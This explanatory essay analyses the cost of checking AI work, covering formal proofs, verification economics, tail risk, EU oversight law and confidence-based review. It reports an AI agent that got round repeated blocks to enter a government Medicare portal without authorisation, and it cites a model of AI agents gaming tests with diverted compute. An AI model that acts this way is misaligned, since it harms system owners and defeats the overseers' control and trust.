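A customer doesn't need to judge every possible program, because they can send back any program they can't tell will stop and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand at least six inches high would need very precise instruments to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but could just ask for a taller one. A checker who may reject borderline work avoids the checks that take the most effort, but turns away some work that was fine.

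The customer can also demand evidence along with the work. For example, confirming that a number is the product of two very large primes can take an enormous amount of computing if the customer has to factor it. If the two primes come with the number, the check takes a moment.

These replies are much weaker if the producer gains from getting bad work accepted. An adversary will avoid handing over anything that looks borderline, and will put the flaw where the checker is least likely to look. Because one flaw is enough for the adversary, the checker has to look everywhere a flaw could be. An AI may have learned to make the kind of mistake that reviewers don't notice, without intending to, if its training rewarded work that reviewers approved.

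Defenders of the general rule can reply that a security hole in a large program is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. People could then rely on others, perhaps including other AI systems, to look for flaws, and judge only the flaws they report. I expect this to work well for a customer who wants to know whether a particular objection is correct, but less well for one who wants to know that nothing is wrong, because a search that finds no more flaws may have missed some. People know of few flaws that are hard to confirm even after someone points them out, but this isn't very reassuring, because people would mostly fail to recognize such flaws even if there were many.

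Whoever commissions the work can often choose a version of the task for which checking is easier, even though it isn't easier in general. Harmful code is hard to recognize in raw HTML, so many websites only let users post in a simpler format that can't express it. The office could likewise restrict its AI to paying accounts that suppliers have already registered through another channel. The AI might still choose the wrong supplier, but the reviewer would only have to consider the registered accounts.

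### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians have gone furthest in demanding evidence with the work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

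Lean checks whether each step in those 13 million lines follows, so no person needs to read them to find out. The check does take computing power. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof and that he needed a machine with 96 processor cores to finish. Lean has also had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through. Still, using Lean to check a proof of this length saves people an enormous amount of time.

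People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as well-formed, but it is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a trivial counterexample to the two-line version.

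Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake, since a false statement has no proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes formal statements that compile but assume a condition that nothing satisfies, or are weaker than the original conjecture. Its pipeline has one AI model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the result with the source. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

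Reading a theorem's formal statement can itself be a lot of work. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of AI agents produced a formal version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. By Buzzard's estimate, about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. When he wrote, he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof exists. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. For most theorems, somebody has to read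 the definitions. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes a case from quantum computing theory in which an author of the original paper joined the team to audit the formal statement and every definition it depends on.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the physics behind the strong nuclear force, shows how much expertise this step can take. OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians a computer-checked proof that a quantum version of the theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on November 3 that they were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones. In a November 25 statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem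 OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Rechecking the original proof would not have revealed this gap, because the proof was valid. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof then passed.

Liang assumes that the effort of checking ordinarily grows in proportion to the length of the output, with formal proof and automated tests as exceptions. The Lean examples fit that exception, since the human work grows with the statement and its definitions but hardly at all with the proof. Liang also notes that even with a perfect automatic check, people must still specify what they want. In an office, software could instantly confirm that the account number in a payment change is valid and matches the request, but it couldn't confirm that the request came from the supplier unless someone had thought to include that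 in the test.

### A map of tasks by the cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model, which came up earlier through Murray's account, gives a formula for how the cost of checking varies from task to task. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, arrange tasks on a line from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task i is i / K, where K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge available to the AI. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the human wage, w. The cost of verifying the result is

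w × t / S

Here t is the feedback time, which is how long the true outcome takes to become apparent, and S is the checker's experience. Feedback takes milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. The cost is divided by S because an expert can foresee the outcome without waiting for it. At a wage of $60 an hour and a feedback time of 10 hours, verification costs $600 if S is 1 and $150 if S is 4.

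A firm is willing to pay at most a budget, B, to verify a task. Comparing both costs with their limits gives four zones.

| | Verification costs less than B | Verification costs B or more |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues classify new mathematical proofs as safe because people can confirm that a proof is right without understanding how the AI found it. The Yang–Mills episode supports this for the steps of a proof, but less so for the statement being proved.

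Their cost of verification is broader than c because it includes the time during which the expert is answerable for a result that might still turn out badly. A regulatory memo takes three hours to check, but a regulator might object to it two years later. In the break-even rule, the three hours belong in c and most of the risk over the two years belongs in L. A long feedback time also affects c, since reviewers who rarely learn how their past decisions turned out have less to go on.

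The zone names can also mislead. If B is p × L and c is the cost of verification, the zones follow the break-even rule. The office's memos then count as safe, while the meeting summaries fall in the Runaway Risk Zone, even though an error in one does almost no harm. The name fits much better where the harm is large but falls on someone other than the firm. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to set B too low in those cases and recommend stricter liability to raise it.

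Catalini and colleagues' main prediction is that the Runaway Risk Zone will grow. Suppose AI can cheaply do the 40% of tasks that are easiest to automate, and doubling K raises that to 80%. If people can afford to check half of all tasks, and ease of checking is unrelated to ease of automation, the zone grows from 20% of tasks to 40%. If the checkable half is also the half that is easiest to automate, as Wei's law would roughly suggest, the zone grows from nothing to 30%. It grows in both cases because raising K expands what AI can do, while what people can afford to check is assumed to stay the same. Better source links, tests or monitoring could expand what people can check too, as Catalini and colleagues say, and much of their advice is about how to do that.

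They also argue that the second limit will move the wrong way, because people will lose the experience that makes them good checkers. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. It settles at the level

S = (routine work + practice) / (fraction lost per year)

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience, S, settles at 5. If AI takes over half the routine work, S gradually falls to 3, and the cost of verification eventually rises by two-thirds. S is still about 3.7 after ten years, so a firm might not notice the decline until its senior staff retire. To prevent it, people would have to triple their practice to 30% of their time. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026)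 says AI could help by letting beginners practise in simulations and gain years of experience in months.

The model is an argument about how these quantities interact, and Catalini and colleagues haven't estimated them from data. Its core version takes the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that people do less routine work as AI does more. The software company that doubled its output is some evidence that unchecked work can grow quickly, but not that checks there had become too expensive.

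Catalini and colleagues predict that verification will become more expensive as junior jobs disappear and experience declines, but this depends on how pay rises with experience. In an extension of their model, pay rises faster than experience, so a reviewer with four times the experience might earn eight times as much. Verification by that reviewer then costs twice as much, which would explain why firms go without expert checks. But by the same formula, verification would become cheaper as experience declined. Their prediction holds only if pay rises more slowly than experience, or if a shortage of experts pushes up the pay of those who remain.

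The equation for experience also leaves out anything people learn by checking AI work. A junior lawyer who reviews a thousand AI-drafted contracts and later hears which ones caused trouble might learn as much as one who drafts a hundred. If so, much less expertise would be lost than the model implies. Without that feedback, the lawyer would probably learn very little.

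## What an undetected error costs

The office's figure of $10,000 for a wrong payment change is partly a guess about what happens after the mistake. Suppose the AI enters the wrong account number for a supplier who receives $2,500 a month. The office then sends $2,500 to the wrong account every month until somebody notices. If that takes k months and the bank recovers a share r of the money, the loss is

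$2,500 × k × (1 − r)

If the error goes unnoticed for four months and none of the money is recovered, the office loses $10,000. If the supplier complains after the first payment and the bank recovers 80% of it, the loss is $500. The AI made the same mistake in both cases, but the first loss is twenty times as large because the error was caught later and nobody could reverse the payments.

Errors often become harder to reverse over time. If a meeting summary gives the wrong deadline, an email can correct it until somebody misses the deadline. Some harm remains even after a full correction. Naito gives the example of a 2020 paper, whose data nobody could verify, that led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of a major trial. The paper was later retracted, but the trial had already lost time.

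A single fault can also repeat across many outputs. According to Cyber Daily's *Services Australia privacy incident* (2026), one printing error sent about 140 people the wrong pensioner concession card, and Services Australia had to halt printing. Likewise, if a client redesigns a form and an AI reads the wrong box on all 500 copies, a loss of $200 per copy adds up to $100,000.

Whether the office counts this as 500 small errors or one large one doesn't change the average loss, but it greatly affects the value of a check. A reviewer who notices the problem on the first form can prevent the other 499 errors, so that check saves far more than $200. The simple break-even rule counts only the error in the output under review, so it undervalues checking where faults repeat.

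Whether an office gains from checking also depends on how much of the loss it bears. Checking a payment change costs $15 and 2% of them are wrong, so the check pays for itself if an error costs the office more than $750. If suppliers absorb more than 92.5% of a $10,000 loss, the office saves money by not checking, even though the check is worth $200 to the office and suppliers combined. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models losses of this kind across a whole economy. In the model, firms' AI agents divert some computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the work behind it. As they divert more, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. Investors in AI take the chance of this loss as given, so they ignore how their own agents raise it for everybody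 else. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off. Spending more on verification alone may not, partly because it raises wages and so makes useful AI work less profitable. The model is theoretical, and Pinter got its illustrative numbers by asking AI models for plausible values.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal AI agent to look into public spending on medicine. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, says in the transcript of *Press conference* (2026) that the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes, and gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. He says it read public and non-public files there and wrote files to the server.

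Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days after that. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

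For nearly twelve weeks, Services Australia had no warning from OpenAI of a security flaw that let outsiders run instructions on its server without a password. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too. The delay mattered mostly because of this extra risk, which, as far as the public record shows, led to no actual harm. OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had seen personal information or deleted data.

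Much of the burden that did arise fell on people who had no part in running the agent. Government security staff had to investigate, and a taskforce and a parliamentary committee took up the case. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian government's plan for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies, including for failing to report such incidents quickly. Penalties would move some of the burden back to the developer and give it a stronger reason to look for incidents and report them.

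A reviewer who read only the agent's answer might have missed the error. The harm came from how the agent obtained its figures on medical spending, and the figures themselves could all have been correct. To catch an error like this, a reviewer has to examine the record of the agent's actions, which may be much longer than the answer.

L for such errors should also be an average over everything that could plausibly have followed, including outcomes that are unlikely and very bad, rather than the harm this one happened to do. Albanese called its direct effects minor but added that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

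### When equal averages are not equally bad

Even a correct average can hide how large a single loss could be. Suppose one stream of AI work makes exactly a thousand errors a week, each costing $10. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of making one error that costs $10 million, and otherwise makes none. Both lose an average of $10,000 a week, so under the break-even rule the office would pay up to $10,000 a week to prevent either loss.

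This is reasonable for an organisation that can absorb the large loss, or that faces many such risks at once. An insurer with 100,000 independent risks of the second kind would expect about 100 large losses in a week and would rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. Its total would be nearly as predictable as the first stream's. This holds only if the risks are independent. If all the insurer's clients use the same AI model, one fault could affect many of them in the same week.

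A single firm with $2 million in reserves can pay $10,000 a week indefinitely, but one $10 million loss would close it. The chance of at least one such loss in ten years is about 41%. It makes sense for the firm to pay more than $10,000 a week to avoid this, because bankruptcy would also wipe out its future earnings.

Bankruptcy can also lead owners who consider only their own money to spend too little on preventing disasters. If the firm can lose only the $2 million it has, its owners lose an average of $2,000 a week, leaving aside future earnings, and the remaining $8,000 falls on creditors and the people harmed. This is one argument for compulsory insurance or regulation.

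Conditional value at risk is the average loss across the worst cases, where the chosen level sets how many cases count. At the 99% level, it covers the worst 1%, or ten weeks out of every thousand. In the second stream, one of those ten weeks typically has a loss of $10 million and the other nine have none, so the conditional value at risk is $1 million.

| Stream | Average weekly loss | Average in the worst 5% of weeks | Average in the worst 1% | Average in the worst 0.1% |
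|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand certain errors of $10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million | $10,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

A related measure, value at risk, is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in a given share of cases. At the 99% level, the second stream's value at risk is zero because 99.9% of its weeks have no loss. Conditional value at risk is more useful here because it accounts for the size of the rare losses.

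An office can combine the measure with the average by giving each a weight. With 90% of the weight on the average and 10% on the worst 1% of weeks, the second stream counts as 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $1 million = $109,000 a week, while the first still counts as $10,000. The office would then pay almost eleven times as much to prevent the second loss. The 10% weight can't be calculated, so the office has to choose it by judging how much to fear a disaster.

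Repeated faults are a common way for ordinary errors to become a tail risk. The office's 200 weekly payment changes contain four errors on average, which cost $40,000 in total. If errors are independent, the worst 1% of weeks have about ten errors and lose about $100,000 each. If instead the AI makes no errors in 49 weeks out of 50 and a fault makes all 200 changes wrong in the other week, the average weekly loss is still $40,000, but the worst 1% of weeks lose $2 million each.

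The main difficulty with any tail measure is the lack of data. If the chance of the $10 million loss is one in a thousand each week, the office has a 59% chance of going ten years without one. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the figure is 95%. Ten years without such a loss is therefore only weak evidence of whether the average loss is $10,000 a week or $1,000. People have to estimate the tail partly from what the AI has permission to do, such as how much money it can move before a person has to approve the payment.

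### Finding the price at which the decision changes

Often nobody can agree on L. Lijo declines to choose a price, because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide clearly don't deserve the same one. He instead calculates the price at which the decision would change, which he calls the break-even defect cost. It compares doing a task with AI to doing it without, including whatever checking people do in each case:

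break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

In Lijo's example, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes, or 600 minutes per extra error, so it is worth using only if dealing with an error later takes less than ten hours on average. A design studio and a law firm could accept these measurements and reach opposite decisions, because an error may take longer to deal with at one than at the other.

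The calculation is only needed when there is a trade-off between time and errors. A tool that saves time without adding errors is worth using however harmful an error would be, and one that takes more time and adds errors is never worth using. A tool that is slower but more accurate also has a break-even point, but it is worth using when the harm from an error is above that point. If it adds 6 minutes per task and prevents 2 errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using when preventing an error is worth more than 300 minutes.

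Lijo borrows the idea from health economics, where researchers divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. A health service can then compare the result with what it is willing to pay.

The office can do the same for its checks. Under the break-even rule, a check is worth doing when an error costs more than c / p.

| Stream | Cost of an error at which checking starts to pay (c / p) | The office's estimate (L) |
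|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | $60 | $5 |
| B. Form extractions | $200 | $200 |
| C. Payment changes | $750 | $10,000 |
| D. Regulatory memos | $900 | $20,000 |

A manager who is unsure whether a bad regulatory memo costs $5,000 or $50,000 doesn't need to find out, because both are well above $900.

The method still depends on measuring the extra errors accurately. If the true number in Lijo's example were 1 per hundred, the break-even point would be 1,800 minutes per extra error; at 5 per hundred, it would be 360. Auditors of the finished work may also miss errors. If they find only half the errors made with and without the tool, they will count 1.5 extra per hundred instead of 3 and calculate a break-even point of 1,200 minutes, which makes the tool look better than it is.

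It also doesn't remove tail risk, because the break-even price applies to the average error. Suppose one in a thousand of the extra errors creates a million minutes of extra work. Those rare errors alone add 1,000 minutes to the average, so the tool isn't worth using even if all the other errors are harmless. A team that has seen only a few dozen errors would probably not know this.

### Errors that the law does not leave to a price

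Some people object to putting any price on certain errors. Suppose a public agency uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, and the AI refuses someone who is entitled to it. If L counts only the money lost, then L for a refused $80 payment is only $80, even though the person may have needed it for rent. Setting L higher doesn't fully answer the objection, because the claimant has a right to the payment. On this view, the agency may not withhold it just because checking costs more than the error.

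The usual reply is that an agency with limited staff puts a price on wrongful refusals whether it wants to or not. If it skips a $15 check that would prevent one wrongful refusal in every thousand cases, it has declined to spend $15,000 to prevent one. This is a good argument for making the trade-off openly, but it doesn't show that the agency should be free to make any trade-off it likes. Legislators often restrict the choice by requiring human involvement for whole categories of decision.

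Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many tools for hiring or for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

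Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to check every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

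These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

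Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is a typical example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

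A separate proposal would have changed Article 22 as part of wider amendments to the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among EU member states dropped the change. The business association EACCNY notes that the existing rules remain in force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

An organisation can't avoid the GDPR rule just by adding a person who approves whatever the computer produces. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

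Where an exception allows automated decisions, much of the checking depends on people who suspect an error in their own case. They may know facts that aren't in the file. But suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 automated refusals are wrong, and only one in ten of the people wrongly refused contests the decision. Even if the agency corrects every contested error, 180 people still don't get what they are owed.

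### Whether required oversight makes bad systems look acceptable

Ben Green argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for this oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without dealing with their problems.

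The overseer may also take the blame. Naito recalls Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears responsibility for a system they don't meaningfully control. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people think they no longer have to worry about an AI once a human looks over its decisions.

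Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could adopt it.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires overseers to have training and authority, and that Article 14 is one of several requirements, which also cover risk management, data quality and accuracy. This answers part of the criticism, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The Act also takes the unusual step of naming a particular human bias, automation bias, and makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example,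 an overseer who understands automation bias can still approve nearly everything if they have only two minutes per case.

Another reply is that involving a person is useful even if they catch few errors, because a refused claimant can explain an unusual situation to them and get an answer. That is a strong reason to give claimants a right to appeal to a person, but a weaker reason to have someone approve each decision without speaking to the claimant.

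Naito argues that where errors are severe, the absolute number of failures matters, so weak oversight can do harm even if the AI has a lower error rate than people do. If the error rate halves but the number of decisions triples, there are one and a half times as many errors.

Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen without the oversight requirement. Suppose caseworkers without AI wrongly refuse 3% of claimants, the AI alone would wrongly refuse 5%, and overseers catch a fifth of the AI's mistakes. Oversight then reduces wrongful refusals from 5% to 4%, which is an improvement if the agency would have used the AI anyway. But if the agency adopted the AI only because the promise of oversight reassured people, wrongful refusals rose from 3% to 4%. Researchers can measure how many errors overseers catch, but finding out whether an agency would have bought the system without oversight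 is much harder.

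## Choosing outputs to check by how likely they are to be wrong

Under the break-even rule, the office checks all of a stream or none of it, because the rule treats every output in the stream as equally likely to be wrong. But a form with blurred handwriting is harder to copy correctly than a typed one, and many AI systems can give each answer a confidence score. If correct outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones, reviewers can check only the low-scoring outputs.

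Researchers call this selective prediction. Software scores each output, and the office sets a threshold. Outputs that score at or above the threshold go straight into use, and a person reviews the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted without review, and the error rate is the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces the error rate if higher-scoring outputs are more often correct.

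The office's 5,000 weekly form extractions contain 25 errors on average. Suppose 20 of those errors are in the 1,000 extractions with the lowest confidence. Then 2% of that group are wrong, four times the average for the stream. With a perfect checker, checking the group costs $1,000 and prevents $4,000 of losses, or $4 for every $1 of checking. The other 4,000 extractions contain 5 errors, so checking them would cost $4,000 and prevent $1,000 of losses, or 25 cents for every $1. If the office checks only the lowest-confidence group, its weekly cost falls from $5,000 to $2,000, including losses from the five errors it doesn't catch.

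### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the rule for where to put the threshold. Chow was writing about pattern-recognition systems, which can reject an item instead of classifying it. The derivation is the break-even calculation applied to one output at a time. Let p now stand for the chance that one particular output is wrong, given everything the office can observe about it. Using the output unread costs p × L on average, and a perfect check costs c. The office should therefore review the output when

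p > c / L

The threshold for a form extraction is 0.5%, the same as the stream's break-even error rate. The office doesn't need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, so an extraction with a 2% chance of error and one with a 20% chance both go to a reviewer.

Scores are most useful in streams close to break-even. Suppose the half of the payment changes with the highest confidence contained only a twentieth of the errors. Those 100 changes would still have an error rate of 0.2%, above their threshold of 0.15%, so the office should check them anyway. For the meeting summaries, even if the 100 with the lowest confidence contained half of the stream's 100 weekly errors, checking them would cost $300 and save $250.

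Reviewing more outputs brings diminishing returns, because people check the riskiest ones first. The next hundred outputs below a threshold of 2% contain about two errors, compared with about half an error at a threshold of 0.5%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) states the general result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections (here, outputs sent for review) equals the threshold.

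A manager who can't put a cost on errors can still use a threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of stating the problem. The manager can assign a cost to each review, as in Chow's version. The manager can instead limit the average loss among accepted outputs and accept as many as possible within that limit. The third option is to fix the share of outputs accepted without review, perhaps because reviewers have time for only 1,000, and minimise the average loss among those accepted. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy has the same form in all three cases: accept outputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, review those above it, and if necessary choose at random among those exactly at it. The proof assumes that the expected losses are known, but in practice estimating them is the main difficulty.

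### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Some reviewers redo the work instead of checking it, and they make mistakes of their own. If a person who redoes an output gets it wrong at rate e, passing it on costs c + e × L, where c is now the cost of redoing the work. Leaving repairs aside, using the AI's version costs p × L. The office should pass the output on when

p > e + c / L

Suppose a specialist takes six hours to write a regulatory memo from scratch, at a cost of $360, and gets 5% of memos wrong. The threshold is 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%. If the AI's version of a routine memo has a 4% chance of being wrong, the office should use it even if the specialist works for free. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the reviewer's expected errors to the cost of review in the same way.

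The rate e also varies. It could be higher for the outputs that score badly, because a document that confuses the AI may confuse the specialist too. It can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) write in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most research on passing work to people assumes their reliability is fixed and overlooks fatigue. Their method predicts a person's current reliability from that person's recent right and wrong answers. It made better routing decisions than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

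A system abstains when it withholds an answer, whether or not anyone else supplies one. It defers when it hands the case to a particular person or another system. In learning to defer, developers train the rule that decides where each case goes, using examples of where the AI and the possible experts each go wrong. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost of using that expert.

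The difference matters when people are better at some cases than others. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong on each of two memos, and the specialist has a 3% chance of error on the first and a 12% chance on the second. A confidence threshold would send the specialist both memos or neither, while a rule that also accounted for the specialist's chance of error would send only the first. Such a rule needs records of how people performed on similar cases, which many offices don't keep.

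### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its values match how often outputs are correct, so that about 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are correct. It ranks well if correct outputs usually score higher than wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

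A calibrated score can be useless for choosing which outputs to check. If software extracts data from forms correctly 99.5% of the time and scores every extraction at 99.5%, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the office can't use them to decide which extractions to read. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared ways of scoring 10,705 answers from one small language model. The model's own stated confidence scores took only eight different values and ranked answers little better than chance. Yet they were among the best calibrated, with an average gap of 7 percentage points between score and accuracy.

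The average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer did much better, with an AUC of 0.80. A simple classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on graded answers to read the model's internal state did best, with an AUC of about 0.88, despite a calibration gap of 22 points. Such a gap is fairly easy to repair. If outputs scored 0.6 turn out to be right 80% of the time, the office can relabel them 0.8. Relabelling can't repair a poor ranking, because it leaves the outputs in the same order.

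The classifier needs thousands of graded answers and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a closed model usually don't provide. A version that used only the text of the question and answer had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer. On 164 questions without a passage, the classifier's AUC was only 0.62.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

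*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ranking can matter when systems are equally accurate. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the AI searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. The researchers used half of the audits to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested it unchanged on the other half. They wanted at least 76% of the final verdicts to be right, counting both accepted and reviewed audits. They did not have anyone carry out the reviews, but assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

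On the first half, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without review and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet the target, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. After review, Sonnet 5 also had more correct verdicts, 85.6% against 82.8%. Its stated confidence ranked its audits better, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.60. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUC were almost uncorrelated, so an office can't use a system's accuracy to judge how well its confidence ranks its audits.

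Reviewing audits at random provides a baseline for these figures. The researchers required each threshold to reach 81% on the first half, which left a margin of 5 points. Reviewing a random Sonnet 5 audit raises its chance of being right from 72.5% to the assumed 90%, so reaching 81% would require reviewing about 49% of the audits, compared with about 48% for GPT-5.4. Using stated confidence to choose audits therefore reduced the share reviewed by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 9 for GPT-5.4.

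Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five levels of confidence, and the only threshold that met the requirement meant reviewing every audit. By the same calculation, reviewing a random 53% of its audits would have met it. Franc and colleagues' policy allows random choice among tied outputs, which would help any office whose AI gives 95% confidence for nearly every output.

The results depend on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. Sonnet 5's policy would still pass if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need them to be right about 80% of the time. The 76% target is also low. About 16% of the unreviewed Sonnet 5 audits were wrong. Since the assumed reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, reviewing those audits would remove only about 6 errors per hundred audits. By the rule for fallible reviewers, leaving them unreviewed makes sense only if a review costs more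 than 6% of the loss from a wrong verdict. At a target of 85%, reviewers had to check more than 90% of every system's audits, but this partly follows from the setup, because 85% plus the margin equals the reviewers' assumed accuracy of 90%.

These studies also give some idea of whether the four-fifths assumption for the form extractions is realistic. The figures in Chatrath and colleagues' results imply that the less confident half of the audits held about 70% of Sonnet 5's errors and 62% of GPT-5.4's. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier would send about 35% of answers to review, and those would include about 83% of the errors. Because the form extractions are exactly at break-even, their weekly cost is simply

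$5,000 × (1 + share of outputs checked − share of errors among them)

| Source of the score | Outputs checked | Errors among them | Weekly cost for form extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | $5,000 |
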